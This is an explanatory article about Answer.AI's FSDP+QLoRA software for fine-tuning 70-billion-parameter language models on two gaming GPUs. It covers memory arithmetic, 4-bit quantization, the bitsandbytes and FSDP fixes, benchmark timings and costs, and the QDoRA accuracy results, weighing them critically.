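# Answer.AI's FSDP+QLoRA: fine-tuning 70-billion-parameter models on gaming GPUs

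## Why does a 70B model not fit on a gaming graphics card?

FSDP+QLoRA is open-source software for fine-tuning large language models on desktop computers. The research company Answer.AI released it on 6 March 2024 with Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington and two engineers from Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open AI tools. It works on 70B models, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which have about 70 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that a model learns). It needs two gaming graphics cards with 24GB of memory each, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 or 4090. The name combines those of two earlier tools. QLoRA trains a small add-on to a compressed model, and Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) splits a model across several graphics processors (GPUs).

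Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Pre-training, the original training from random weights on a very large body of text, is a far bigger job, and the project did not make it possible on a home computer. Answer.AI's announcement, *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), blurs the difference with a footnote that allows "training" to mean either. Two days later, in a short blog note with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) clarified that the work was fine-tuning an existing model.

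Answer.AI was three months old at the time. Howard (2023), in *A new old kind of R&D lab*, had introduced it as a company that he and the entrepreneur Eric Ries were starting with $10 million from the investor Decibel VC. It planned to make better use of existing models rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, and to include problems that the big laboratories might think too small. Cheap fine-tuning fitted that plan, and the company had a theory about why nobody had achieved it. It argued that academics need publications, and combining existing tools rarely counts as novel enough. Large technology companies had already bought expensive GPUs, and startups would struggle to justify free software and public research to their investors. This is Answer.AI's own account of why it suited the job, so it deserves some caution, but the dates lend it support, because FSDP had been public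 since 2021 and QLoRA since May 2023.

In March 2024 Answer.AI put the cost of a desktop computer with two RTX 4090s at under $10,000, or less than half that with second-hand parts. It put a single H100, Nvidia's data-centre card, at around $40,000. Renting a machine with two 3090s cost about $0.60 an hour. Answer.AI reckoned that gaming cards calculate nearly as fast as data-centre cards that cost ten times as much. But gaming cards had at most 24GB of memory, while the best data-centre cards of the time had 80GB.

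### What training keeps in memory

Software usually stores each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. The weights of a 70B model therefore take up 140GB before training starts, which is too much even for an H100.

Training also needs memory for gradients, optimizer records and activations. The software computes a gradient for every weight it trains, a number that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error. The optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages per trained weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer produces from the training text. The software needs them again when it works backwards through the layers to find the gradients.

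*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages. At that rate, full fine-tuning of a 70B model takes at least 840GB, the combined memory of 35 gaming cards, before counting activations. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), an influential paper on training memory, includes that copy and counts 16 bytes per parameter, which would be 1,120GB for a 70B model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reported more than 780GB for a 65B model, which agrees with the 12-byte count.

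The memory needed for activations is harder to estimate because it grows with the length of each training text and the number of texts the GPU processes at once. Gradient checkpointing greatly reduces this memory by saving activations at only a few points and using extra computation to recreate the rest when they are needed.

Weights, gradients and optimizer state don't have to stay on the GPU permanently. Yuan and colleagues keep them in the computer's main memory and stream them to the GPU layer by layer. In 2026 they trained models of up to 120 billion parameters this way on one data-centre card. But the 12 bytes per parameter still had to be stored in main memory, and their machine had 1.5TB of it.

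### Four-bit weights

Quantization reduces the memory that weights take up by storing each one in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the weights of a 70B model take up 35GB, which is still too much for one 24GB card. Answer.AI therefore planned to split them evenly across two cards, which puts 17.5GB on each and leaves 6.5GB per card for everything else.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. To preserve more precision, the software divides the weights into small blocks, 64 at a time in QLoRA. It stores the largest absolute value in each block as the block's scaling constant, divides every weight in the block by it, and replaces each result with the nearest of 16 allowed values between −1 and 1. Multiplying by the constant later recovers an approximation of the original weight. Small blocks limit the effect of an unusually large weight, which increases the constant for its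 whole block and leaves the other weights sharing only a few of the 16 values.

A model in this form can still generate text well, but ordinary training cannot improve it. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, the next value above zero in QLoRA's number format is about 0.008, so a weight at zero has to move by about 0.004 before it rounds to anything new. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the highest rate that Dettmers and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning was 0.00005, so every step rounds back to zero. Rounding is also a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the optimizer which way to move the weight.

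There are ways around this. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) uses a "straight-through estimator", which treats the rounding step as if it had a usable slope, but it rounds from 16-bit weights, so training loses the memory saving. More recent methods change low-bit weights directly. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses a gradient only to choose where to look, then tries candidate changes and selects among them by their measured error. Answer.AI said in 2024 that "regular approaches" cannot train a quantized model, and with that qualifier the statement still holds.

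### Training an adapter instead

QLoRA avoids the staircase by leaving the 4-bit weights alone. It builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for 16-bit models. They freeze a layer's weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

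In a layer of 8,192 × 8,192, a typical size in a 70B model, W contains 67,108,864 weights. At rank 64, the value used in an example in Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation*, B and A contain 8,192 × 64 weights each, or 1,048,576 together. That is 1.6% as many as W, and only the weights in B and A need gradients and optimizer state.

LoRA does not reduce the memory that the frozen weights take up. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, from 1.2TB to 350GB, which is the size of 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each. A 70B model would likewise still need 140GB or more. Dettmers and colleagues removed most of this by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits and keeping only the adapter in 16. The effect on the example layer, at 12 bytes per trained parameter, is as follows.

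| Memory for one 8,192 × 8,192 layer | Weights, with any adapter | Gradients | Adam's averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 134MB | 134MB | 537MB | 805MB |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 136MB | 2MB | 8MB | 147MB |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 37MB | 2MB | 8MB | 47MB |

At each layer, QLoRA converts the layer's weights, W, from 4 bits back to 16, multiplies the input by them, and adds the adapter's output. It converts them again during the backward pass, because computing the gradients for adapters in earlier layers requires W. It never computes a gradient for W itself.

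The paper contributed three more techniques. The first is a number format called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4). Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so if the format's 16 values were evenly spaced, the outer ones would be nearly unused. NF4 places its values close together near the middle (0, 0.080, 0.161) and far apart at the edge (0.723, 1), so that each should represent about the same number of weights. In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 27.4 with NF4, 34.3 with 4-bit integers and 29.5 with the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats.

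Double quantization reduces the memory used by the scaling constants. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or 4.4GB on a 70B model. Dettmers and colleagues also compress these constants, to 8 bits each, in groups of 256 with one 32-bit constant per group. This cuts the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight, or 1.1GB. The 3.3GB saved matters because the two cards have only 6.5GB each to spare.

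Paged optimizers help keep training from running out of GPU memory. When a long text briefly fills the GPU, Nvidia's memory system moves the optimizer state to main memory and brings it back for the next update.

With QLoRA, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B model on a single 48GB professional card, and a 33B model on a 24GB gaming card in under 12 hours. QLoRA seemed to preserve accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models from 7B to 65B averaged 53.1% after QLoRA and 53.0% after 16-bit LoRA. The QLoRA paper did not show that the method matches full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B, because that comparison would have cost too much.

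The 65B run only just fitted. Dettmers and colleagues list their 4-bit 65B model at 41GB, which leaves about 7GB of a 48GB card for the optimizer, gradients and activations. Their memory estimates assume one 512-token text at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and even so the 33B model slightly overflowed a 24GB card without paging. Answer.AI warned that training a 65B model on anything but short texts would run out of memory. That rules out teaching a model to handle long documents, which requires long examples. The lack of memory also forces very small batches of one or two texts, so the GPU takes a long time to get through a dataset.

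### Using more than one card

A second card is the obvious remedy, and before 2024 people used several in one of three ways.

Many hobbyists placed the first layers of the model on one card and the next layers on another, which Hugging Face's Transformers library does with a single setting. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so only one card works at a time. Half of the computing power is idle with two cards, and seven-eighths is idle with eight.

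With Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), a feature of the machine-learning library PyTorch, each card holds a complete copy of the model and processes different texts at the same time. The cards then combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Four cards process the data about four times as fast as one, but the whole model has to fit on each card. In *PyTorch FSDP*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) expected full training under DDP to run out of memory beyond about one billion parameters on a 40GB card. QLoRA would raise that limit considerably, but a 70B model's 35GB of weights still would not fit on a 24GB card.

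FSDP, which Meta's PyTorch team developed from the ideas in *ZeRO*, splits the model and still lets all the cards work at once. With two cards, each permanently stores half of every layer. The cycle for one layer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out in the same order, runs like this:

1. Gather: the cards send each other their halves, so that both briefly have the whole layer.
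2. Compute: each card runs the layer on its own texts.
3. Discard: each card deletes the half it received, and the next layer begins.
4. On the way back, the cards gather the layer again and compute its gradients. They add these up between them, each card keeps the part that belongs to its own half, and both delete the borrowed weights.

A card therefore needs room for its share of the model plus the largest group of layers it gathers at once. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so at 4 bits one layer adds only about 0.44GB to the card's 17.5GB share.

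FSDP moves more data between the cards than DDP does. By the formulas in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), FSDP moves as much data as three gathers, because it gathers the weights twice and distributes the gradients once. DDP moves as much as two gathers when it combines the gradients. Zhao and colleagues give the same ratio of 1.5. They hide much of the delay by fetching the next layer while the current one is still computing, and on data-centre cards FSDP ran about as fast as DDP for small models. With a frozen model the gap in traffic is wider, because DDP would exchange only the small adapter gradients, whereas FSDP still has to move every frozen weight twice. Even at 4 bits, each of two cards receives about 35GB per training step. Gaming cards also lack the fast direct links that data-centre cards use for this traffic.

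FSDP had already solved the memory problem for those who could pay. Four H100s have 320GB of memory in total, enough to hold the 140GB of 16-bit weights with room left for training, but Answer.AI priced such a machine at around $150,000. Applying FSDP to QLoRA's 4-bit weights looked like a way to do the same on a desktop, but FSDP could split only floating-point numbers. *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024) explained that most quantization libraries stored their weights as integers.

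## How were sharding and 4-bit fine-tuning made to work together?

Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI and Tim Dettmers discussed combining FSDP with QLoRA in late 2023. Dettmers introduced Howard to Titus von Koeller, the Hugging Face engineer who helped maintain bitsandbytes, Dettmers's open-source library for quantized models. Howard and von Koeller tried the two tools together and documented what broke, and Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI wrote a small script for testing fixes. According to *You can now train a 70b language model at home*, the team repeatedly thought it was nearly finished and then found another problem. Most of the fixes were short, but it was hard to work out how several separately written libraries interfered with each other.

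### Storing 4-bit weights as floating-point numbers

Bitsandbytes packs two 4-bit weights into each byte and stores the result with an 8-bit integer data type. FSDP rejects arrays of that type, although splitting frozen weights only requires copying bytes, not arithmetic. In early 2024, Benjamin Warner of Answer.AI and von Koeller independently thought of letting users choose the data type, so they could pick one FSDP accepts. Warner had a prototype within 24 hours.

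The new option, `quant_storage`, can label the same bytes as bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format that many language models use. At 4 bits each, the weights of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix take up 33,554,432 bytes, which fill 16,777,216 bfloat16 slots with four weights in each. FSDP gives each of two cards half of the slots, or 16.8MB. The slots' bfloat16 values are meaningless, but no calculation uses them. Once a card has gathered the whole matrix, bitsandbytes reads the raw bytes and recovers the weights. This change was small because the bitsandbytes code already worked on raw bytes, whatever their label.

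Converting the bytes to bfloat16 numerically, instead of just relabelling them, would corrupt the weights. Each weight is a code from 0 to 15 that picks one of the 16 allowed values. Suppose one byte holds the codes 11 and 5. Its value as an integer is 11 × 16 + 5 = 181. A numeric conversion would preserve the value 181 but store it as the bits 0100 0011 0011 0101, which bitsandbytes would read as four unrelated codes (4, 3, 3 and 5) instead of the original two.

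FSDP has a mixed-precision setting that converts weights to a chosen type before computing with them. If a user stored the packed weights in 32-bit slots and set FSDP to compute in bfloat16, FSDP would round each slot to 16 bits and destroy about half the codes. Warner and colleagues therefore tell users to store the packed weights in the same type they choose for that setting.

### Keeping the information needed to decode the weights

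To decode a matrix, bitsandbytes needs the matrix's scaling constants and original shape, which it kept in a dictionary attached to the packed weights. When FSDP splits a model, it creates new arrays for the pieces and does not copy the dictionary, so the GPUs could not decode the weights they held.

Answer.AI reused a fix that Dettmers and others had already begun. Bitsandbytes now keeps a second copy of the record on the layer, the software object that does the multiplication, and passes it back to the weights whenever the layer runs. FSDP does not send the record between cards either, so each card must quantize the model to produce its own. Each card therefore holds the constants for the whole model in addition to its share of the weights. For a 70B model with double quantization, the constants take up about 1.1GB.

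With those two changes, the team trained on its first batch of data. Another fault appeared with CPU offloading, which keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU only when needed. Bitsandbytes quantized weights whenever they moved to a GPU, without checking whether they were already quantized. Offloaded weights move to the GPU at every training step, so bitsandbytes kept treating the packed codes as ordinary weights and quantizing them again. Warner found that this effectively turned the pre-trained model into random weights. He added a flag that marks weights as already quantized.

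All three changes went into bitsandbytes on 17 January 2024 through Warner's *Initial FSDP Support for QLoRA Finetuning* (2024), which he prepared with his colleague Kerem Turgutlu. The team had already used them to fine-tune Llama 2, Mistral and TinyLlama models.

The flag also caused two tests to fail in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters. Users sometimes merge a finished adapter into the model by decoding the weights, adding the adapter and quantizing the sum. The merged weights inherited the flag, so bitsandbytes did not quantize them. Sourab Mangrulkar of Hugging Face traced the fault and confirmed that a change to PEFT fixed it. According to bitsandbytes' *Releases*, version 0.43.0 added official support on 8 March, two days after Answer.AI's announcement.

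### Loading a model larger than one card

The January changes were not enough for a 70B model, because the loading software still put the whole model on one GPU to quantize it.

Main memory was also a problem. FSDP runs a separate process for each card, and by default each process loads its own copy of the model. With two cards, the 16-bit copies of a 70B model take up 280GB. FSDP has a low-memory mode in which only the first process loads the weights and FSDP then distributes them, but Warner's January changes did not work with it. If only the first process quantized the model, the other would lack the information needed to decode the weights. Its arrays would also still be the original size, so FSDP could not match them with the smaller packed ones.

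Warner solved this by having every process load and quantize the model one layer at a time. The first process moves each packed layer to main memory. The other process quantizes the same layer, keeps the record and immediately discards the weights, leaving an empty placeholder of the right size. FSDP later gives each card its share of the weights. Both cards quantize every layer, but neither has to hold the whole model, and main memory needs only one 35GB copy of the weights. In the released script, each card handles a few layers at once to save time.

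Other libraries needed workarounds. PEFT moved the decoding record off the GPU when it added adapters, so Warner temporarily disabled that behaviour. Turgutlu wrote a separate version of LoRA that worked with Warner's changes. Howard had spent weeks studying Llama-Recipes, Meta's example code for fine-tuning with FSDP, and used it to build a minimal script covering all the steps. With these changes and the script, the team fine-tuned a 70B model on two RTX 3090s for the first time.

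Hugging Face's Transformers library could not load models this way at first. Mangrulkar added layer-by-layer loading on 13 March, in *Add support for FSDP+QLoRA and DeepSpeed ZeRO3+QLoRA* (2024).

### Separating the adapters from the frozen weights

FSDP divides a model into units, and it splits and gathers each unit as a block. All the weights in a unit must have the same floating-point type, and they must be either all trainable or all frozen. QLoRA breaks the second rule because it places a trainable adapter beside each frozen matrix.

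Answer.AI took its solution from Llama-Recipes. Each of the 80 layers of Llama 2 70B forms one unit, except that the adapter matrices inside it get their own units. At rank 64, an adapter matrix for an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix has 524,288 numbers, about half the one-million minimum that Warner and colleagues suggest for a unit.

Each layer also contains a few weights that bitsandbytes does not quantize. If these are in bfloat16, FSDP can put them in one unit with the packed weights, provided the packed weights' storage type is also set to bfloat16. Hugging Face's *FSDP-QLoRA* guide explains that every quantized matrix needs its own unit if the types differ.

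### One training step on two cards

Suppose two 24GB cards are fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, each processing two texts of 2,048 tokens at a time. With CPU offloading, the packed weights start in main memory.

Each card copies its half of the first layer, about 0.22GB, from main memory. The cards then exchange halves, and each runs the layer and its adapters on its own texts.

Flash Attention 2 handles the attention step in each layer, where the model compares each token with those before it. A simple program would store a score for every pair of tokens, or 4.2 million scores for a 2,048-token text. It would store a separate table of scores for each of the layer's many attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. Flash Attention 2 calculates the scores in small blocks and combines the results as it goes, so the full table never has to fit in the card's memory.

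When the card finishes the layer, it deletes the gathered weights and, with gradient checkpointing, most of the activations. If it saves only the input to each layer, it stores 2,048 × 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 34MB per text for each layer and 2.7GB for all 80.

After the last layer, the card works backwards through the layers. It gathers each one again, reruns it from the saved input and calculates gradients for the adapters. The two cards combine their gradients, and FSDP moves the results to main memory, where the CPU updates the adapters.

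The original plan was to keep 17.5GB of weights on each card, but in practice CPU offloading was needed to leave enough room for training. With the weights offloaded and the batch described above, Whitaker, Warner and Turgutlu (2024) measured peak use of about 15GB per card in *Benchmarking QLoRA+FSDP*. Adding the 17.5GB of weights would have far exceeded the 24GB available. Their script can also offload the saved activations, which they thought might in theory make a 16GB card sufficient.

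With offloading, each card also copies its own half of the model from main memory twice per step, which raises the weights it receives from about 35GB to about 70GB.

Offloading also complicates gradient accumulation, which imitates a large batch by adding up the gradients from several small ones before each update. When offloading is on, FSDP uses only the newest combined gradient instead of adding it to the earlier ones. According to PyTorch's *fully sharded data parallel* notes, accumulation then works only in a mode where the cards postpone combining their gradients.

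### The memory bug and a second quantization method

Even after these fixes, the team could not use texts as long or batches as large as it had hoped. Memory use rose faster than text length, and with long enough texts a quantized model needed more memory than an unquantized one. The same thing happened with bitsandbytes alone, so FSDP was not the cause.

The explanation came in July 2024 with bitsandbytes 0.43.2. The library had been keeping activations that are needed only to calculate gradients for the main weights, which QLoRA never trains. According to the release notes, this wasted 10.1GB per 1,024-token text for a 70B model. That alone is more than the 6.5GB the original plan left free on each card.

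Until then, Answer.AI told bitsandbytes users in its instructions, *fsdp_qlora* (2024), to switch on "re-entrant" checkpointing, one of PyTorch's two versions of gradient checkpointing. As PyTorch's source code shows, this version saves a layer's inputs during the forward pass and runs the layer with gradient tracking off. Bitsandbytes therefore stored extra activations only during the backward pass, when the card reruns the layers one at a time.

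While looking into the problem, the team asked Daniel Han, who develops the fine-tuning library Unsloth, about other promising projects. Han suggested HQQ, a quantization method from the company Mobius Labs. NF4's assumption that weights follow a bell curve makes bitsandbytes fast but can reduce accuracy, because real weights don't fit the curve exactly. Methods such as GPTQ run sample texts through the model and use the results to adjust the quantization, which can take hours or days. HQQ fits its settings directly to the weights and needs no sample texts. Answer.AI described HQQ as 50 times faster than GPTQ on a 70B model and more accurate.

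Turgutlu had HQQ working with FSDP within days, because it needed nearly the same changes as bitsandbytes. The software labels HQQ's packed weights as floating-point for FSDP, then changes the label back before decoding them because HQQ's code expects integers. HQQ's maintainer asked whether they could avoid the relabelling by not registering the weights as model parameters. Turgutlu (2024), in *HQQ FSDP*, replied that FSDP would then not split them, which would defeat the purpose. The relabelling slowed HQQ slightly, adding about a quarter of a second to each forward pass of a 70B model in the maintainer's test on an older Nvidia card.

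In Turgutlu's test on a 7B model with 512-token texts, HQQ used half as much memory as bitsandbytes, and the model learned about equally well with either. Much of that saving probably came from the bitsandbytes bug. Answer.AI's instructions describe HQQ as only "a bit more memory efficient" for long texts and large batches when re-entrant checkpointing is on.

### How regular was the desktop computer?

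In its announcement, Answer.AI promised fine-tuning on "a regular desktop computer" with two or more gaming GPUs, but the computer also needed an unusual amount of main memory. Splitting a quantized 70B model across two cards took just over 128GB of it at the start, and training then used about 110GB. The packed weights account for only 35GB. Warner and colleagues attribute the extra memory used at the start to FSDP's overhead when it splits the model.

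Whitaker's machine had 128GB of RAM, and his first attempt at a 70B model crashed when the RAM filled up. He got past the initial peak in memory use by adding a 10GB swap file, which is disk space that the computer uses as spare memory. Answer.AI recommended 10–20GB of swap for anyone with 128GB of RAM.

A home user could buy all of these parts, and Whitaker's machine had an older motherboard and no direct link between its cards. But gaming computers in 2024 typically had 16GB or 32GB of main memory and one graphics card, so "regular" overstated how common such a machine was. Whitaker and colleagues also found that CPU offloading made training many times slower on one rented computer with slower memory and a weak processor.

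## How fast, cheap and accurate was it?

Whitaker, Warner and Turgutlu timed the software on several machines in February and March 2024. Their standard job in *Benchmarking QLoRA+FSDP* was one pass through 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. With Llama 2 70B, Whitaker's two RTX 3090s took 11,795 seconds (3 hours 17 minutes), processing about 178 tokens a second. Two RTX 4090s took 4,399 seconds (1 hour 13 minutes), processing about 477 tokens a second. Memory use peaked at 14.92 GiB per card on both machines. The texts were dummy data, so the runs measured speed but not how well the model learned.

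Many fine-tuning jobs are larger than this. At the same speeds, 10,000 texts of that length would take about 32 hours on the 3090s and 12 on the 4090s, and 100,000 would take about 13 days and 5 days, respectively. Electricity cost little. Whitaker had capped the 3090s at 280 watts each, so they used at most 1.8 kilowatt-hours on the standard job, and the 4090s used less than one kilowatt-hour.

### Gaming cards against data-centre cards

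The project was based on the argument in *You can now train a 70b language model at home* that gaming cards perform much like data-centre cards costing ten times as much. To check this against the benchmarks, the table below gives each machine's time for the 70B job, and that time multiplied by the number of cards. The A5000 and A6000 Ada are workstation cards, and the A100 is the data-centre card that preceded the H100.

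| Cards | Memory per card | Time (seconds) | Card-seconds | Rental cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × RTX 3090 | 24GB | 11,795 | 23,590 | not given |
| 2 × RTX 4090 | 24GB | 4,399 | 8,798 | not given |
| 2 × A5000 | 24GB | 9,688 | 19,376 | $2.37–4.14 |
| 4 × A5000 | 24GB | 4,829 | 19,316 | $2.36–4.13 |
| 8 × A5000 | 24GB | 2,613 | 20,904 | $2.55–4.47 |
| 2 × A6000 Ada | 48GB | 5,867 | 11,734 | $3.72–5.22 |
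| 4 × A6000 Ada | 48GB | 2,904 | 11,616 | $3.68–5.16 |
| 2 × A100 | 40GB | 3,277 | 6,554 | $3.28–3.75 |
| 4 × A100 | 40GB | 1,266 | 5,064 | $2.53–2.90 |
| 8 × A100 | 40GB | 672 | 5,376 | $2.69–3.08 |
| 4 × H100 | 80GB | 667 | 2,668 | $3.48–3.53 |

Per card, the data-centre H100s were 3.3 times as fast on this job as the gaming 4090s and 8.8 times as fast as the gaming 3090s. The A100s, also data-centre cards, were at best 1.7 times as fast as the 4090s.

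That does not disprove the narrower claim about how fast the cards calculate, because the cheaper machines spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive. Calculation became the limit only on the H100s, where raising the batch from 8 texts to 12, or switching from QLoRA to 16-bit LoRA, made little difference to the time.

The case for gaming cards is stronger on purchase price. Answer.AI estimated that a machine with four H100s cost about $150,000 and a desktop with two 4090s cost under $10,000. The H100 machine was therefore at least 15 times as expensive, but it was only 6.6 times as fast.

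Faster rented machines cost more per hour but finished sooner, so the total cost of the job differed by less than $3 across the rented machines in the table, from $2.36 to $5.22. Four A100s did it in 21 minutes for less than $3. Two 3090s at $0.60 an hour would have cost about $2, if the rented machine was as fast as Whitaker's. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about low-cost AI, later reported renting a pair for $0.66 an hour to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B. At the A100 price, $10,000 would pay for roughly 3,700 of these jobs, which would take the 4090 desktop six months to run.

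The benchmark document's text says the eight A5000s took 16 minutes, but the table lists 2,613 seconds, or about 44 minutes. The 16-minute figure looks like a mistake, since the table's time roughly fits the text's statement that the eight A5000s were about 4.6 times as fast as the two 3090s.

### When splitting the model does not help

A quantized 7B model fits on one card, and Whitaker and colleagues found that it trained slightly faster with a full copy on each card than when split across them. On the 3090s, QLoRA took 875 seconds with full copies and 936 with the model split. The difference was much larger for LoRA with 16-bit weights, which took 881 seconds with full copies and 1,199 with the model split, because splitting it meant moving four times as much data. On the 4090s, splitting added 4% to the time for QLoRA and 10% for LoRA.

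Quantization can save time when the links between cards are slow, because 4-bit weights are less data to transfer, though decoding them takes extra work. With the 7B model split across the 3090s and one 512-token text per card, QLoRA took 1,082 seconds and LoRA took 2,597. Larger batches also help, because the cards transfer the weights once per batch however many texts it contains. Going from one 2,048-token text per card to ten cut the QLoRA time from 1,564 seconds to 936.

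Most of the 4090 machine's speed advantage seems to come from the cards themselves, including the power cap on the 3090s, and a smaller part from its faster connections. The 4090s were 1.9 times as fast on the 7B model when each card held a full copy, a setup in which the cards exchange little data. They were 2.7 times as fast on the 70B model. The team had expected the connections to matter most, because the 4090 machine's motherboard gave both cards a full-speed link and Whitaker's older motherboard did not.

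CPU offloading made little difference to speed on either desktop with Yi 34B, which fitted in GPU memory with or without it. Offloading let each card process four texts at a time instead of two, which roughly offset the extra copying. The 3090s took 4,830 seconds with offloading and 5,041 without, while the 4090s took 2,061 and 2,072. On machines with four or eight A5000s, however, offloading was slower even with twice the batch size.

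Smaller models also left room for long texts. With offloading, two 4090s could fine-tune Mistral 7B on 24,576-token texts, but processed about a quarter fewer tokens per second than with 2,048-token texts.

Quantization is optional when memory is plentiful. Akhmetzhanov and Park (2026), in *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs*, fine-tuned models of one to two billion parameters on a single RTX 4090. QLoRA reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 3.9 compared with LoRA, but because of the added decoding, it was rarely the best option once they counted energy use.

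### QDoRA

On 22 April 2024 Answer.AI released a second method, which it hoped would fix a weakness of adapters. LoRA often matches full fine-tuning, but on some tasks it falls short. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, had proposed a variant that adjusts the length and the direction of each column of a weight matrix separately:

W′ = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

W is the frozen matrix and BA is the LoRA product. The term ‖W + BA‖ is the length of each column, so dividing by it scales every column to length 1 and keeps only its direction. The vector m then sets each column's length. Training changes m, B and A. At the start, m contains the column lengths of W, and B is zero, so W′ equals W.

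A column with two entries, (3, 4), has length 5. If the adapter adds (3, 0), LoRA produces (6, 4), which points in a new direction and is 44% longer. DoRA scales it back to length 5, giving about (4.2, 2.8), unless training has also changed m. DoRA can also lengthen a column without changing its direction.

LoRA has trouble with that second kind of change, because stretching every column by its own factor usually requires a full-rank update, which a product of two thin matrices can only approximate. DoRA adds one number per column. For the 8,192 × 8,192 layer in the earlier example, that is 8,192 numbers on top of the 1,048,576 in a rank-64 adapter.

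Liu and colleagues got the idea for DoRA from comparing how different fine-tuning methods changed a vision-language model. With LoRA, the weight columns that changed more in direction also tended to change more in length. The relationship was slightly negative with both full fine-tuning and DoRA. They suspected that learning both kinds of change at once was difficult with LoRA. In their commonsense reasoning tests, DoRA beat LoRA by 3.7 percentage points on LLaMA 7B and by 1.0 on LLaMA 13B.

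QDoRA applies the same formula with W stored in 4 bits. In *Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA*, Turgutlu (2024) also added a quantized version of Llama-Pro, which trains whole new layers instead of adapters. The software freezes and quantizes the original layers and inserts a new one after every ten. Each new layer is a copy of the one before it, with its output matrices set to zero so that it has no effect at first.

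### The Orca-Math test

Turgutlu compared the methods on Orca-Math, a set of about 200,000 school-level word problems with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with one pass over 10,000 or 100,000 of them and tested it on 500 others. An answer counted as correct if its final number matched the one in the dataset.

| Method | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.182 | 0.260 |
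| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantization | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| QLoRA | 0.098 | 0.118 |
| QDoRA | 0.176 | 0.312 |
| Quantized Llama-Pro | 0.134 | 0.134 |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 0.068, or 0.080 when the prompt included five worked examples.

Howard's introduction to the post described QDoRA as "as accurate for continued pre-training as full weight training". The scores are consistent with that claim but can't establish it. With 100,000 training examples, QDoRA got 156 problems right and full fine-tuning got 130. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 11 percentage points in QDoRA's favour. With 10,000 examples, the scores differed by three problems, with an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points either way. Turgutlu reported only one result for each method and dataset size, and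 repeated training runs might add more variation.

With 100,000 examples, QDoRA beat QLoRA by 19 points, a gap far too large to be sampling error. It also clearly beat the quantized version of the fully fine-tuned model, by 14 points. That second comparison matters to anyone who needs a 4-bit model at the end, but the gap depends on how they quantize the fully fine-tuned model. Turgutlu used NF4 and noted that GPTQ or a similar method should lose less accuracy.

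The scores cover one model and one kind of task. The post also included training curves for Llama 3 8B, in which QDoRA and full fine-tuning again did better than QLoRA, but the curves measured loss rather than correct answers.

A bigger problem is that every method used the same untuned learning rate, 0.00001. Turgutlu called the results preliminary and thought tuning might eventually put full fine-tuning ahead. But the rate was more likely to put the adapters at a disadvantage. *fsdp_qlora*, Answer.AI's own instructions, uses a rate 20 times higher, 0.0002, in its example run for comparing its QLoRA code with an existing trainer.

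### What later comparisons found

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets as long as it had adapters on all the layers, and it used about two-thirds as much arithmetic. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

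Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when a dataset contains more information than the adapter can store. As a rough guide, a network can hold about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing text takes about 1 bit per token. Turgutlu's adapters had about 140 million parameters, enough to memorize about 280 million tokens. Even if all 100,000 Orca-Math examples had filled the 2,048-token limit, the dataset would have had only 205 million tokens. Plain LoRA should therefore have had enough capacity to match full fine-tuning, so QLoRA's score of 0.118 looks more like the result of poor settings than a limit of the method.

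The same estimate weakens the claim about continued pre-training. Continued pre-training usually means further training on a very large body of text, often billions of tokens, so a set of word problems is a poor test of it. The earlier research that Thinking Machines Lab cites also found that LoRA underperforms on such large datasets, and DoRA's extra parameters would barely increase the adapter's capacity.

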